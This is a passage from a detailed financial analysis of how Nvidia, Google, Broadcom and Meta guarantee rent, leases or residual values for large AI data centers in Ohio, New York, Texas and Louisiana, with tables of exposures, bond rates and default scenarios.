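| 50% | $10.5 billion | $26.3 billion | $42.0 billion |

Small yearly risks add up over a 20-year lease, so even a 50 percent chance of default is less extreme than it may seem. A company with a 1 percent chance of defaulting each year has an 18 percent chance of defaulting at some point in those 20 years. At 3 percent a year, the chance is 46 percent.

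These figures assume an early default. If OpenAI defaulted after the guaranteed values had halved, and new leases covered the same share of them, every figure in the table would halve. The table leaves out the rent and power costs that Nvidia might have to pay while SB Energy looked for tenants.

### Why the losses would come together

This calculation wrongly treats the chance of default and the value of a new lease as independent, when both depend on demand for AI. If businesses stopped increasing their spending on AI, OpenAI would be more likely to miss its rent, and SB Energy would find it harder to replace OpenAI as a tenant.

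Suppose AI demand has an 80 percent chance of being strong and a 20 percent chance of being weak.

| | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that OpenAI defaults | 5% | 80% |
| Shortfall after reletting, as a share of $105 billion | 10% | 80% |
| Contribution to the expected loss | $0.4 billion | $13.4 billion |

The total expected loss is $13.9 billion. That is almost three times the $5 billion implied by multiplying the average chance of default, 20 percent, by the average shortfall, 24 percent, because defaults mostly happen when the buildings are hardest to let.

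State of AI makes the same argument and adds that no AI campus of several gigawatts has ever needed a new tenant. There is no comparable sale or lease from which to estimate what the Ohio buildings would earn without OpenAI. Estimates based on ordinary data centers could be badly wrong, because those are much smaller and often near large cities.

Nvidia would have other losses at the same time. It has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, and shareholders usually recover little when a company becomes insolvent. In July, it held $99 billion of investments in other companies, including AI developers and businesses that finance AI infrastructure. A slump would reduce the value of many of those investments. Nvidia would also have to pay for more of the capacity it has promised to rent from cloud companies.

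Lost chip sales could cost more than any of these. Colette Kress, who was then running Nvidia, estimated that the major AI laboratories would provide about 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reports. Losing that revenue would be painful but manageable for a company with so many other customers, but some of those customers buy chips to rent to the laboratories. Nvidia wrote in August that one AI company, which it did not name, accounted for a meaningful amount of revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. If the 15 percent counts only what the laboratories buy directly, Nvidia depends on them for more than 15 percent of its data center revenue.

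A default for reasons specific to OpenAI would be much less damaging. If OpenAI's users moved to Anthropic or Google, those companies would need computers to serve them. Nvidia might then lose its investment in OpenAI but sell more chips to OpenAI's rivals, though Google could meet much of its extra demand with chips it designs itself.

### OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia

OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays under the guarantee. State of AI describes this as a loop and concludes that Nvidia could not collect the money, because OpenAI would owe it only after failing to pay its rent.

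This is mostly right if OpenAI is insolvent. Unless OpenAI has pledged assets to secure its promise, Nvidia would have to share what was left with OpenAI's other unsecured creditors. If Nvidia paid $50 billion and recovered 10 cents on the dollar, it would lose $45 billion and might wait years for the other $5 billion. OpenAI would also probably spend most of its cash trying to avoid bankruptcy before filing.

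But a company can miss its rent without being insolvent. OpenAI might run short of cash for a few months while it waited for new investment, and could repay Nvidia once the money arrived. Or it might no longer want the Ohio site, perhaps because it had found cheaper computing elsewhere. The duty to repay reduces any temptation to stop paying rent, because a solvent OpenAI would save little by leaving Nvidia to cover it.

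The promise therefore lowers the chance that Nvidia will have to pay but does little to reduce its worst-case loss. An investor estimating that loss should count on almost no reimbursement.

### Whether another customer could use the site

Nvidia claims that another customer could use the site because its chips run CUDA, the software platform developers use to program them. Many organizations already write software for CUDA, so they could use the computers installed for OpenAI without rewriting that software from scratch.

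The argument is stronger for the computers, which the guarantee does not cover, than for the buildings. After a default, lenders who had financed OpenAI's chips might remove and sell the servers, and a new tenant would have to buy its own. A company that could afford the rent might not be able to afford this equipment. Nvidia estimates that equipping all nine guaranteed buildings would cost $150 billion to $200 billion, an average of about $17 billion to $22 billion per building.

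Nvidia's exclusive right to supply the site also limits who would want to rent it. Google and Amazon are among the few companies that could fill such large buildings, but both design their own AI chips. If the restriction applied to them as tenants, they would have to use Nvidia's chips or rent elsewhere. Nvidia could presumably waive the restriction to avoid a large payment to SB Energy, but it would then give up what it received for the guarantee.

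Because the guarantees cover separate leases in nine phases, SB Energy could offer the buildings to several companies. Each would take less than half a gigawatt if the phases are about equal, whereas State of AI imagines a single company taking all 4.25 IT gigawatts in rural Ohio. If all the buildings became vacant at once, they would still compete with one another, which would push down the rent.

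Electricity may be the best reason for another company to move in. If power is still scarce in the 2030s, a finished building with a working connection could save a tenant years of waiting. Burke (2026) argues in *NVIDIA's Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI's Ohio Data Center* that lenders are comfortable with land, buildings and grid connections as security because these last for decades, unlike chips. The site would have less of an advantage if the gas plants were late or utilities elsewhere had caught up with demand.

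Nvidia's claim would hold only if OpenAI failed while other customers were still growing and could pay for new chips as well as rent. This is possible, since Anthropic's sales were rising quickly in the autumn of 2026 while OpenAI's stalled, and other large technology companies had asked about the Ohio site's power. In a general slump, however, Nvidia could have to look for tenants among companies that were canceling their own data centers.

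### Exclusivity and chip sales

Nvidia has disclosed no cash fee for the Ohio guarantee. On the day of the announcement, State of AI noted that Nvidia had not said what it received in return. Nine days later, Nvidia said in its quarterly report that it gave the guarantees in exchange for the exclusive right to supply the site. The exceptions to that right are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would let OpenAI install some of its own chips.

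Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment would bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, assuming about 1.5 million processors. That is roughly 1.4 to 1.9 times the $105 billion cap. Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, puts the revenue at about two to five times Nvidia's exposure, but he estimated that exposure at $42 billion to $85 billion from Nvidia's public remarks about costs and did not use the disclosed cap.

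Nvidia also mentions a total of roughly $600 billion through 2030, which State of AI compares with the $105 billion cap. This comparison makes the deal look better than it is, because the $600 billion covers all of OpenAI's existing and planned purchases of Nvidia equipment, most of which would go to other sites. Those purchases amount to about 12 gigawatts, or 16 if Nvidia guarantees the rest of the Ohio campus.

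Nvidia's operating income was about 67% of its revenue in the quarter to October. At that margin, one generation of equipment in Ohio would earn it about $100 billion to $134 billion before tax. The highest expected loss in the earlier table, $42 billion, is well below that.

The guarantee may not have created all of those sales. OpenAI might have bought many of the same chips for another site, or Nvidia might have sold them to someone else while supplies were short. The expected loss should therefore be weighed only against the profit Nvidia would not have earned without the guarantee. At the lower revenue estimate, an expected loss of $13 billion would be worthwhile if the guarantee was responsible for at least 13 percent of the first generation's sales. An expected loss of $42 billion would require at least 42 percent.

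The order of payments helps Nvidia, because it would sell the first generation of chips as the buildings opened, while a default might come years later. Sales of later generations are much less certain. Exclusivity prevents OpenAI from replacing its Nvidia chips with a competitor's, but OpenAI could still keep the old ones for longer than Nvidia hopes.

Nvidia would lose some of this advantage if it also supported the borrowing for the chips. Under its August partnership with six financial institutions, it may guarantee part of the equipment's value in some projects. Burke puts the limit at 25 percent of the collateral's value. Guaranteeing that much for the first generation of equipment in Ohio would add $37.5 billion to $50 billion to Nvidia's exposure. Nvidia has not announced such support for the site, and the August agreements were only preliminary.

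### The SB Energy stake and the option

Nvidia's investment in SB Energy is much smaller than its guarantee. The first $1.5 billion buys shares at a 10 percent discount, so they would be worth about $1.67 billion at the offering price, a gain of $167 million. That gain alone would be poor compensation for guaranteeing $105 billion. The shares could become much more valuable if SB Energy completes its data centers, but they would probably fall sharply if OpenAI defaulted, because SB Energy depends heavily on OpenAI as a tenant.

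The option on the remaining 3.75 IT gigawatts may be more valuable. At Nvidia's estimated revenue per gigawatt, each generation of equipment there would bring in another $132 billion to $176 billion, and Nvidia can decline the option if OpenAI struggles to pay for the first buildings.

### The effect on AMD and Broadcom

Nvidia made the deal after OpenAI had spent a year looking for other suppliers. OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest competitor in AI processors, and received warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares. It also ordered about 10 gigawatts of custom chips that it is designing with Broadcom. Burke sees the guarantee as a way to buy exclusivity and argues that it shuts AMD and Broadcom out of OpenAI's largest announced campus.

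He applies this to all 8 IT gigawatts, but the published contract confirms exclusivity only for the 4.25 gigawatts that Nvidia guarantees. The guarantee also does not cancel OpenAI's agreements with AMD and Broadcom. OpenAI could put their chips in other data centers, including those it rents through cloud companies.

How much business AMD and Broadcom lose depends on whether OpenAI can find enough other sites. If buildings with power are as scarce as Nvidia says, each one reserved for Nvidia leaves fewer for AMD and Broadcom, which might have to wait even if OpenAI preferred their chips. If sites become easier to find, OpenAI can use Nvidia's chips in Ohio and other suppliers' chips elsewhere, and exclusivity will be worth less to Nvidia.

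Burke sees little chance of AMD or Broadcom matching the guarantee soon. AMD has no comparable program for raising money from outside lenders, and Broadcom leaves customers to finance their own buildings. AMD's warrants could make OpenAI richer if AMD's shares rise, but a landlord cannot count on them to cover 20 years of rent.

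## Google's guarantees for Anthropic and Fluidstack

A year before Nvidia signed the Ohio contract, Google began guaranteeing rent at data centers that will run its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). The tenant at the first sites was Fluidstack, a young British company that builds and runs computing clusters for AI developers. By September 2025, Google had promised to cover up to $6.5 billion of rent on other companies' data centers (Dina, 2026). *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes the guarantees as Google's way of selling TPUs in competition with Nvidia. A year later the total was $48 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026).

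### The TeraWulf and Cipher leases

The first two landlords, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, were bitcoin miners. They already had land with large power connections, which AI companies were struggling to find.

TeraWulf agreed on August 14, 2025 to lease Fluidstack more than 200 megawatts at its Lake Mariner campus in western New York. Google guaranteed $1.8 billion of the rent and received warrants for about 41 million TeraWulf shares, or 8 percent of the company, according to TipRanks. Four days later, Fluidstack leased another building, and Google added $1.4 billion to its guarantee in return for warrants for 32.5 million more shares. In both deals, Google received warrants for about 23 million shares per billion dollars guaranteed.

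In September, Cipher Mining leased 168 megawatts at Barber Lake, near Colorado City, Texas, to Fluidstack. Cipher announced that Google would guarantee $1.4 billion and receive warrants for about 5.4 percent of Cipher's shares. In November, Fluidstack leased another 39 megawatts there, and Google raised its guarantee by $333 million, according to The Block's *Cipher Mining lands full-site Fluidstack lease, moves to raise $333 million*.

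Both landlords then sold bonds to pay for construction. Cipher's bonds carry 7.125 percent interest, according to Cahill (2025), a law firm that worked on the sale. TeraWulf's carry 7.75 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

| | TeraWulf, Lake Mariner | Cipher, Barber Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 378 megawatts | 207 megawatts |
| Rent over the first ten years | $6.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
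| Google's guarantee | $3.2 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Google's warrants, as a share of the landlord | 14% | 5.4% |
| Bonds for construction | $3.2 billion | $1.73 billion |
| Interest rate | 7.75% | 7.125% |

At each site, Google's guarantee equals the amount of the bonds. The same is true of TeraWulf and Fluidstack's joint venture in Abernathy, Texas. The rent there comes to $9.5 billion over 25 years, but Google guaranteed only $1.3 billion, according to TeraWulf's law firm, Paul, Weiss. The venture borrowed the same amount. Google evidently based its guarantees on what the landlords needed to borrow rather than what the tenant would owe.

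Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion, nearly three times as much per gigawatt as Google guaranteed at Lake Mariner and Barber Lake. Construction costs explain much of the difference, since Cipher expected to spend $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, about half of SB Energy's average. Nvidia's guarantee also covers power and transmission costs. Its cap is about a quarter more than the guaranteed Ohio buildings would cost at SB Energy's average.

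### What the landlords could borrow

Because Google backed the rent, Cipher could fund most of Barber Lake with debt. Cipher estimated that the full site would cost $1.9 billion to $2.3 billion to build, so the bonds would pay for 76 to 93 percent of it. TeraWulf raised nearly twice as much as Cipher, and both companies raised the money before their buildings could earn any rent.

It is harder to say how much interest Google's guarantee saved the landlords. Neither sold similar bonds without it, so Epoch AI could not isolate its effect at Lake Mariner. Cipher announced an $800 million sale of interest-free notes on the same day as its first Fluidstack lease, according to TheEnergyMag's *Cipher Taps Google-Backed $3B AI Hosting Deal, Plans $800M Notes Offering* (2025). Those notes are not comparable, because investors could convert them into Cipher shares and were betting on the share price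 rather than relying on Google to repay them.

The rates of more than 7 percent suggest that investors treated the construction bonds as high-yield debt, even though Google was backing the tenant. Epoch AI suggests this was because of possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. At Lake Mariner, Google's guarantee of each lease starts when the lease does, as Nvidia's does in Ohio. Until the buildings open, investors depend on TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner that has promised to fund their completion.

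Cipher's bondholders have first claim on nearly all the project's assets, and Google pledged its Cipher warrants to them as extra security until the site is complete, according to TheEnergyMag's *Cipher Plans $1.4B Debt Offering to Fund Texas HPC Data Center* (2025). The warrants are weak protection, because Cipher's shares would probably fall if it could not finish its main project.

Cipher will also have to refinance, because its bonds fall due in 2030 while the leases run for ten years. Cipher expected to keep 80 to 85 percent of its original Fluidstack rent after running costs. If the added space is as profitable, the site will earn about $315 million a year and pay $123 million of that in interest. Five full years of what remains would repay only about $960 million of the $1.73 billion in bonds.

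SB Energy's construction lenders would also depend on refinancing once the guarantee was in force. They could learn from Cipher's experience how much cheaper the new debt is. But most of the guaranteed Ohio buildings are due to open by 2030, so SB Energy will have to raise most of its construction money before it knows the result.

### Two financings for Anthropic

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American data centers with Fluidstack. Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy turned out to be three of the five sites.

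The chips and the buildings have different lenders and guarantors. Google guarantees the rent on the buildings, while Broadcom, which helps Google design the TPU systems, guarantees most of the roughly $35 billion in financing for them. Some coverage missed this distinction, including ifeng's Chinese-language article *谷歌母公司为Anthropic提供350亿美元融资支持 加码美国AI数据中心建设* (2026), which credited Google with supporting the $35 billion.

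| | Chips | Buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower | One company set up for the deal | A separate company for each site |
| Debt | $34.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Source of repayment | Anthropic's five-year leases | Fluidstack's rent |
| Guarantor | Broadcom, up to $29 billion | Google |

The companies' documents support this division. Apollo (2026) announced the $35 billion jointly with Broadcom and the investment firm Blackstone. Their announcement describes more than a gigawatt of computing equipment for Anthropic at Fluidstack's sites. Broadcom (2026) then disclosed in its quarterly report that it had guaranteed a customer's five-year lease payments on racks of AI chips. It did not name the customer, but the date and amount match the announced deal.

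### Broadcom's guarantee of the chips

The borrower, AI XPV Platform, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments repay the lenders. It borrows in about sixteen stages as the equipment arrives, so the debt is never much more than the value of the racks securing it. Broadcom's exposure rises with each delivery and falls as Anthropic pays.

The lenders divided the debt into three parts, or tranches. Epoch AI gives their terms:

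| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. If the borrower still owed $20 billion on the first two tranches and the racks sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the remaining $8 billion and the B lenders would get nothing from the sale. If the racks sold for $22 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get $2 billion.

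Broadcom's guarantee is a residual value guarantee like Nvidia's, but the shortfall is measured against a loan on chips rather than the value of a building lease. The two guarantees are about the same size relative to each company's operating cash flow. Broadcom's operations produced $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter to May 2026, so its maximum payment equals about eight months of cash flow at that rate. The Ohio cap equals between eight and nine months of Nvidia's. Broadcom's guarantee covers five-year leases, while Nvidia's could last for 20 years.

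The gap between the A2 and B rates, 2.75 percentage points or $660 million a year on $24 billion, is the best available measure of what a chip supplier's guarantee is worth to a borrower. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders.

Even so, the A2 lenders charged nearly 1.5 percentage points more than the 4.3 percent Broadcom paid on five-year notes it sold in January. Some of that gap may reflect changes in the market by June, but the guarantee also has a cap and conditions that Broadcom's own notes lack.

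### The five data center sites

Epoch AI divides the debt for the buildings by site.

| Site | State | Capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | New York | 378 megawatts | $3.2 billion |
| Barber Lake | Texas | 207 megawatts | $1.7 billion |
| Abernathy | Texas | 168 megawatts | $1.3 billion |
| River Bend | Louisiana | 245 megawatts | $3.3 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Indiana | 430 megawatts | $5.7 billion |

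TeraWulf and Cipher paid 1.4 to 2 percentage points more in interest than the A2 lenders charged for chips, even though buildings last much longer than chips and Google has far more cash flow than Broadcom. The market may have changed between late 2025 and June 2026, and the two deals attracted different kinds of investors, but the most likely explanation is timing. The chip lenders pay for equipment that is ready to install and that Broadcom's guarantee covers. The bondholders paid for buildings that did not yet exist, with a guarantee that would start later.

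SB Energy's first loans for Ohio will resemble the building bonds. If it borrowed about $67 billion, which is 80 percent of the cost of the guaranteed buildings, it would owe $5.2 billion a year in interest at TeraWulf's rate, or $4 billion at 6 percent. SB Energy might get a lower rate than TeraWulf because SoftBank owns it, or a higher one because it needs much more money.

### What Google could do with an empty building

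If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes toward the landlord's debt. Across its guarantees, Google generally has the right to use the space itself or sublet it, according to Sean.

Taking over a lease would be much easier for Google than for Nvidia. Google runs one of the largest cloud businesses and has signed $130.5 billion of its own leases that have not yet started, mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure. It could use one of Fluidstack's sites instead of a building it had planned to rent elsewhere, while Nvidia would mainly be looking for another customer.

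Google also competes with Anthropic. If Anthropic failed because its users had moved to Google's Gemini models, Google would need more data centers, and these buildings would suit its chips. It would still lose money on its shares in Anthropic, and in a general slump it might not need the space.

Fluidstack could fail through its own mistakes while Anthropic was still paying its bills, a risk that OpenAI avoids in Ohio by leasing directly. Such a default would probably cost Google the least, because Google could take over the lease and keep Anthropic as the user.

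A default by Anthropic would be more serious, because it would affect both guarantors at once. Broadcom might want to sell the racks, while Google would have to pay for the halls that house them. The two would do best to cooperate, because TPUs are probably worth more installed in a working building than in storage. Google is also the most obvious buyer. In Ohio, nobody has announced who will finance OpenAI's chips, so it is unclear whether their owner would share Nvidia's interests.

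Google has less spare cash than its size suggests. In the first nine months of 2026, its parent Alphabet spent $132 billion on buildings and equipment, more than the $127.1 billion its operations produced. Alphabet has promised another $27.7 billion of lease guarantees but has not yet signed them. Google could pay large claims by borrowing or building less for itself. But Nishball and colleagues argue that even the largest cloud companies cannot guarantee the trillions of dollars of computing the industry plans. They expect lending to stall unless lenders learn to judge AI projects without such guarantees.

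### Whether lenders still need a guarantor

Epoch AI is more optimistic, concluding from Anthropic's financing that a lack of funding is unlikely to be what limits the growth of AI computing in the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue when it announced its plans, yet investors lent nearly $50 billion for them.

Only $4.5 billion of the lending came without a guarantee from Google or Broadcom. Anthropic's later deals also weaken the idea that fast growth can replace a guarantor. Its annualized revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Yicai's *谷歌担保背书 Anthropic得州数据中心正洽谈融资150 亿美元* (2026) reports that in July a group of banks was still negotiating for Google's support before lending $15 billion to Nexus Data Centers, which plans a campus for Anthropic in Hubbard, Texas. One of Yicai's sources said that Google would guarantee only the minimum the banks required.

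The Texas proposal is closer to the Ohio contract than the Fluidstack deals are, because Anthropic is the direct tenant under four leases and Google's guarantee would also cover Anthropic's payments for electricity from an on-site gas plant. A TeraWulf project in Kentucky also resembles Ohio. ServerNews' *Google выступит поручителем по кредиту TeraWulf при строительстве ЦОД для Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a 20-year lease there in July for $19 billion, and that by November Google had agreed to support the borrowing.

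### From five sites to one campus

The largest of the five Fluidstack sites, Meridian Arc, has slightly less capacity than an average Ohio building. Its $5.7 billion of debt is not far below the $7.4 billion that SB Energy might borrow for one building. So investors have already financed projects about the size of a single Ohio lease when a chip designer guaranteed the rent.

They have not financed nine of them for the same landlord in the same place. The debt for all five Fluidstack sites is less than a quarter of what SB Energy might borrow for the guaranteed buildings. Several developers are building those sites in four states, so a late power line in Indiana would not delay the site in New York. In Ohio, one developer is responsible for every building, and late gas plants could delay most of them.

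The smaller sites would also be easier to fill with new tenants. A company that needed 200 megawatts could take all of Barber Lake, which has about a twentieth of the capacity Nvidia has guaranteed.

All five sites that Google guarantees depend on Anthropic's payments, however, so Anthropic's failure could leave 1.43 gigawatts without a user at once. An investor could limit that risk by buying bonds for one site and then lending to a developer with a different tenant. SB Energy will have to persuade lenders to keep financing buildings for OpenAI, and those that cap their exposure to any one company will eventually have to stop.

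## Meta's residual value guarantee in Louisiana

In October 2025, investors lent $27.3 billion for Hyperion, a single data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. That is nearly twice the debt on the buildings at all five Fluidstack sites, and Fortune's *Meta's $27 billion bet* (2025) called the financing the largest private debt offering ever. Meta has committed to rent the campus for only four years, but it has also given a residual value guarantee that applies if it leaves.

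### The joint venture and its bonds

Meta formed a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm (Meta, 2025). Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent and Meta owns 20 percent, and they agreed to split development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions. Those costs cover the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections, but not the chips. Meta had already started construction, so it contributed the land and the unfinished buildings. Blue Owl's funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta took out about $3 billion.

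Blue Owl's side raised its money by selling bonds through Beignet Investor, a company set up to issue them. The bonds pay 6.58 percent interest and fall due in 2049. They are rated A+, five steps above the lowest investment grade, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. S&P was the only agency to rate them. The buyers included PIMCO and BlackRock, two of the world's largest bond investors. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of the bonds.

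Beignet borrowed more than the whole campus will cost to build, although Blue Owl's share of that cost is about $21.6 billion. The $5.7 billion borrowed beyond that share probably pays interest during construction, because the bonds cost about $1.8 billion a year in interest and Meta's leases do not start until 2029.

### How a four-year lease can support bonds due in 2049

Meta can renew each lease for a total of up to 20 years, until the bonds fall due in 2049. Meta (2026) puts the rent for the first four years at $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year, in its quarterly report for March. Repaying $27.3 billion at 6.58 percent interest in equal yearly installments over 20 years would take about $2.5 billion a year. The rent could repay the bonds if Meta stayed for the full 20 years, the rent held steady and most of it went to the bondholders.

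If Meta left after four years, however, the bondholders would still be owed about $24 billion. If the lease were their only protection, their repayment would depend on what another company would pay for a very large campus in rural Louisiana.

Meta's guarantee deals with that risk. If Meta ends or does not renew a lease during the first 16 years of operations, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay the difference between the property's fair value and a set threshold. The thresholds for all the properties total about $28 billion and decline over time.

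Suppose the total threshold has fallen to $25 billion when Meta leaves after four years. Meta pays $10 billion if the campus is then worth $15 billion, and the full $25 billion if it is worth nothing. Either way, the venture has $25 billion in property and cash, enough to repay the bonds if the property sells for its estimated value. Bondholders can rely on Meta for repayment whether it stays or leaves, so the short lease could support long-term bonds.

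The starting threshold is about 3 percent more than the bond amount. Meta seems to have based its guarantee on the debt, as Google did at the Fluidstack sites.

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, asked Louisiana's utility regulator to investigate the arrangement. According to its *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, Beignet would sell the campus if Meta left and repay the bondholders before keeping any of the proceeds. Meta, as the parent company, guarantees the rent and the payment for any shortfall. Earthjustice says that payment would be large enough to return Blue Owl's investment with a profit. But the starting threshold is only about $700 million above the debt, so the guarantee seems to protect bondholders much better than Blue Owl.

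Meta also took on most of the completion risk. It will pay for cost overruns above 105 percent of the budget, according to *Study*, by the investment blogger findvalue23. On a $27 billion budget, the venture would pay only the first $1.35 billion of overruns. If construction is late, Meta must still pay its full rent and gets the money back gradually through credits. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* attributes the A+ rating to this transfer of construction risk. SB Energy has no such protection in Ohio, where OpenAI pays nothing until a building is ready.

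### What the bonds cost compared with Meta's own debt

findvalue23 reports that Meta's own bonds due in 2053 cost it 5.44 percent a year, 1.14 percentage points less than the Hyperion bonds. CoreWeave paid a similar premium of 0.9 points on its chip loan backed by Meta. findvalue23 estimates that Hyperion's higher rate will cost about $6.5 billion over 24 years, but this assumes the whole debt stays outstanding. If the debt were repaid in equal amounts from 2029, the extra cost would be about $5.5 billion.

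S&P rated the Hyperion bonds one step below Meta, which would not normally explain such a large gap in yields. The guarantee is capped and conditional, so investors had reason to ask for a higher yield than on Meta's own bonds. They may also have wanted compensation for buying in a private sale. Global Finance reports that private deals yield one to two percentage points more than publicly traded bonds.

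The bonds' price rose by about 10 points when trading began, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026). With equal repayments from 2029, a bond bought at 110 percent of its face value would yield about 5.6 percent, close to the rate on Meta's own debt. Once trading began, investors therefore seem to have seen little difference in risk between the two. Much of the premium was a gain for the first buyers, worth about $2.7 billion on the whole issue, and Meta could probably have borrowed more cheaply.

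### How Meta's promise differs from Nvidia's

| | Hyperion, Louisiana | First 4.25 IT gigawatts, Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Meta | OpenAI |
| Guarantor of the value | Meta | Nvidia |
| Length of lease | 4 years, renewable up to 20 | 20 years |
| When the guarantor pays | After Meta chooses to leave | After OpenAI defaults |
| Limit on the guarantee | About $28 billion, declining | $105 billion in total |
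| Main bearer of completion risk | Meta | SB Energy and its backers |

Meta's threshold serves the same purpose as the guaranteed minimum value in Nvidia's contract, but Meta largely controls whether it will have to pay. It could be financially healthy and leave because it found cheaper space elsewhere. Before leaving, it would compare the cost of leaving with the cost of staying. In the example above, if the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta could pay $10 billion to leave or about $12.3 billion to stay another four years. If the campus were worthless, leaving would cost $25 billion, about the same as eight years of rent.

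Leaving would therefore cost Meta the most when bondholders most needed it to stay, which makes the four-year lease less flexible than it looks. Unlike Meta, which decides for itself whether to leave, Nvidia does not control whether OpenAI stops paying its rent in Ohio.

Bondholders in Louisiana depend on Meta for both the rent and the guarantee, and if it became insolvent, it might pay neither. In Ohio, Nvidia could still pay if OpenAI failed. The Louisiana bondholders accepted this risk because Meta is financially strong. Its profit in the first three months of 2026 was $26.8 billion, nearly enough to pay the full $28 billion guarantee.

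### The dispute over Meta's balance sheet

Meta does not include the Hyperion bonds in its own debt. If it did, they would add 46 percent to the $58.75 billion of long-term debt it reported at the end of March 2026.

The accounting rule at issue concerns variable interest entities, which include companies set up with too little of their owners' money to operate without other financial support. A company must consolidate such an entity, adding its assets and debts to its own accounts, if it meets two conditions:

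- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It could have to absorb significant losses, or could receive significant benefits, from the entity.

Meta puts its maximum exposure at $45.99 billion, made up of the $28 billion threshold, $12.31 billion of rent, its $2.37 billion stake and about $3.3 billion that it still expects to contribute. Potential losses of that size are plainly significant, so the dispute is about power. Meta argues that the most important decisions are about finding future tenants and selling the buildings, and that it does not control those decisions.

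A reasonable argument for this is that the venture's income is fairly predictable while Meta pays its rent, so most decisions that could change its financial results come after Meta leaves. But Meta also manages construction, will manage the property and decides whether the venture needs another tenant. The more likely Meta is to stay for 20 years, the less those later decisions matter.

Meta's auditor, EY, approved the accounting treatment without qualification. It also listed the treatment as a critical audit matter, a label for areas that require especially difficult judgment, and EY called its work on Meta's decision "especially challenging". IFR treats this as a warning that the decision was close, though EY did not find that Meta had broken the rules.

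In February 2026, the rating agency Moody's criticized large technology companies more broadly for disclosures that may not show the full extent of their liabilities. In its account of Moody's position, Capacity's *Meta's $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) explains that a lease's short first term and a residual value guarantee can both keep obligations off the balance sheet.

Consolidation would not settle that objection, because different rules apply to Meta's promises as a tenant and guarantor. Companies generally record a lease when it begins, which will be 2029 for Hyperion, and count renewal periods only if they are reasonably certain to renew. Meta has recorded no liability for the guarantee because it considers a payment improbable.

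These positions can be consistent. If Meta had a 60 percent chance of renewing, it would be neither reasonably certain to stay nor likely to leave. But an investor should expect Meta either to keep paying rent or to risk a payment under the guarantee. At the initial rate, 20 years of rent would total about $62 billion, five times the commitment Meta reports for the first four years.

IFR argues that Meta gained little from this treatment because its debt was not high enough that it needed to hide more. Meta says it chose the venture for flexibility, since it cannot be sure how much computing it will need as AI develops. That is a plausible reason for a short lease, but the guarantee reduces that flexibility.

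### The El Paso deal of July 2026

IFR doubted that other companies could rely on the Hyperion structure, because another auditor might require consolidation. Meta used the structure again less than five months later for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with BlackRock's funds in place of Blue Owl's, but this does not show that other companies' auditors would accept it.

| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
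| Planned capacity | 2.06 gigawatts | 1 gigawatt |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Debt | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Starting threshold of Meta's guarantee | $28 billion | $13 billion |
| Initial lease | 4 years | 4 years |
| Bonds due | 2049 | 2048 |

Meta again owns 20 percent and guarantees the value of the campus for the first 16 years of the leases. Capacity describes Meta's partners in such ventures as bearing the residual value risk, but Meta bears most of it during those years. The starting threshold is 4 percent above the debt, almost the same margin as in Louisiana.

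Investors demanded a higher return this time. Capacity reported during the sale that they were seeking yields above 7 percent. BlackRock first offered the bonds at a yield about 2.875 percentage points above that of 10-year US Treasury bonds, according to 金融界's *贝莱德发售123亿美元高评级债券 用于Meta得州数据中心* (2026), in Chinese. Demand then narrowed the gap to about 2.6 points, and the final gap was about 0.4 points wider than Hyperion's, according to 中财网's *贝莱德123亿Meta数据中心债券获资金追捧* (2026), also in Chinese. Orders reached $20 billion, or 1.6 times the bonds on offer, compared with an average of about four times for the year.

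Capacity interprets the higher rate as a sign that investors had begun to judge each project more on its own merits and rely less on Meta's name. But investors had also become more cautious about Meta's ordinary debt. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sells $25 Billion of Debt as Investor Worry, Fatigue Builds* (2026) reports that nearly all the bonds Meta sold in April carried higher risk premiums than those it had sold in October. Technology companies were borrowing so much that investors could demand better terms from all of them, so the El Paso rate is weak evidence of new doubts about residual value guarantees.

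The rate still matters for Ohio, because SB Energy will borrow in the same market. In the earlier example, raising the rate from 6 to 7 percent would reduce the largest possible loan for the guaranteed buildings from $96 billion to about $88 billion. Although Nvidia has a higher credit rating than Meta, SB Energy's first loans could carry a rate above 7 percent because Nvidia has not taken on the completion risk.

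## OpenAI sites leased through Oracle without a chip supplier's guarantee

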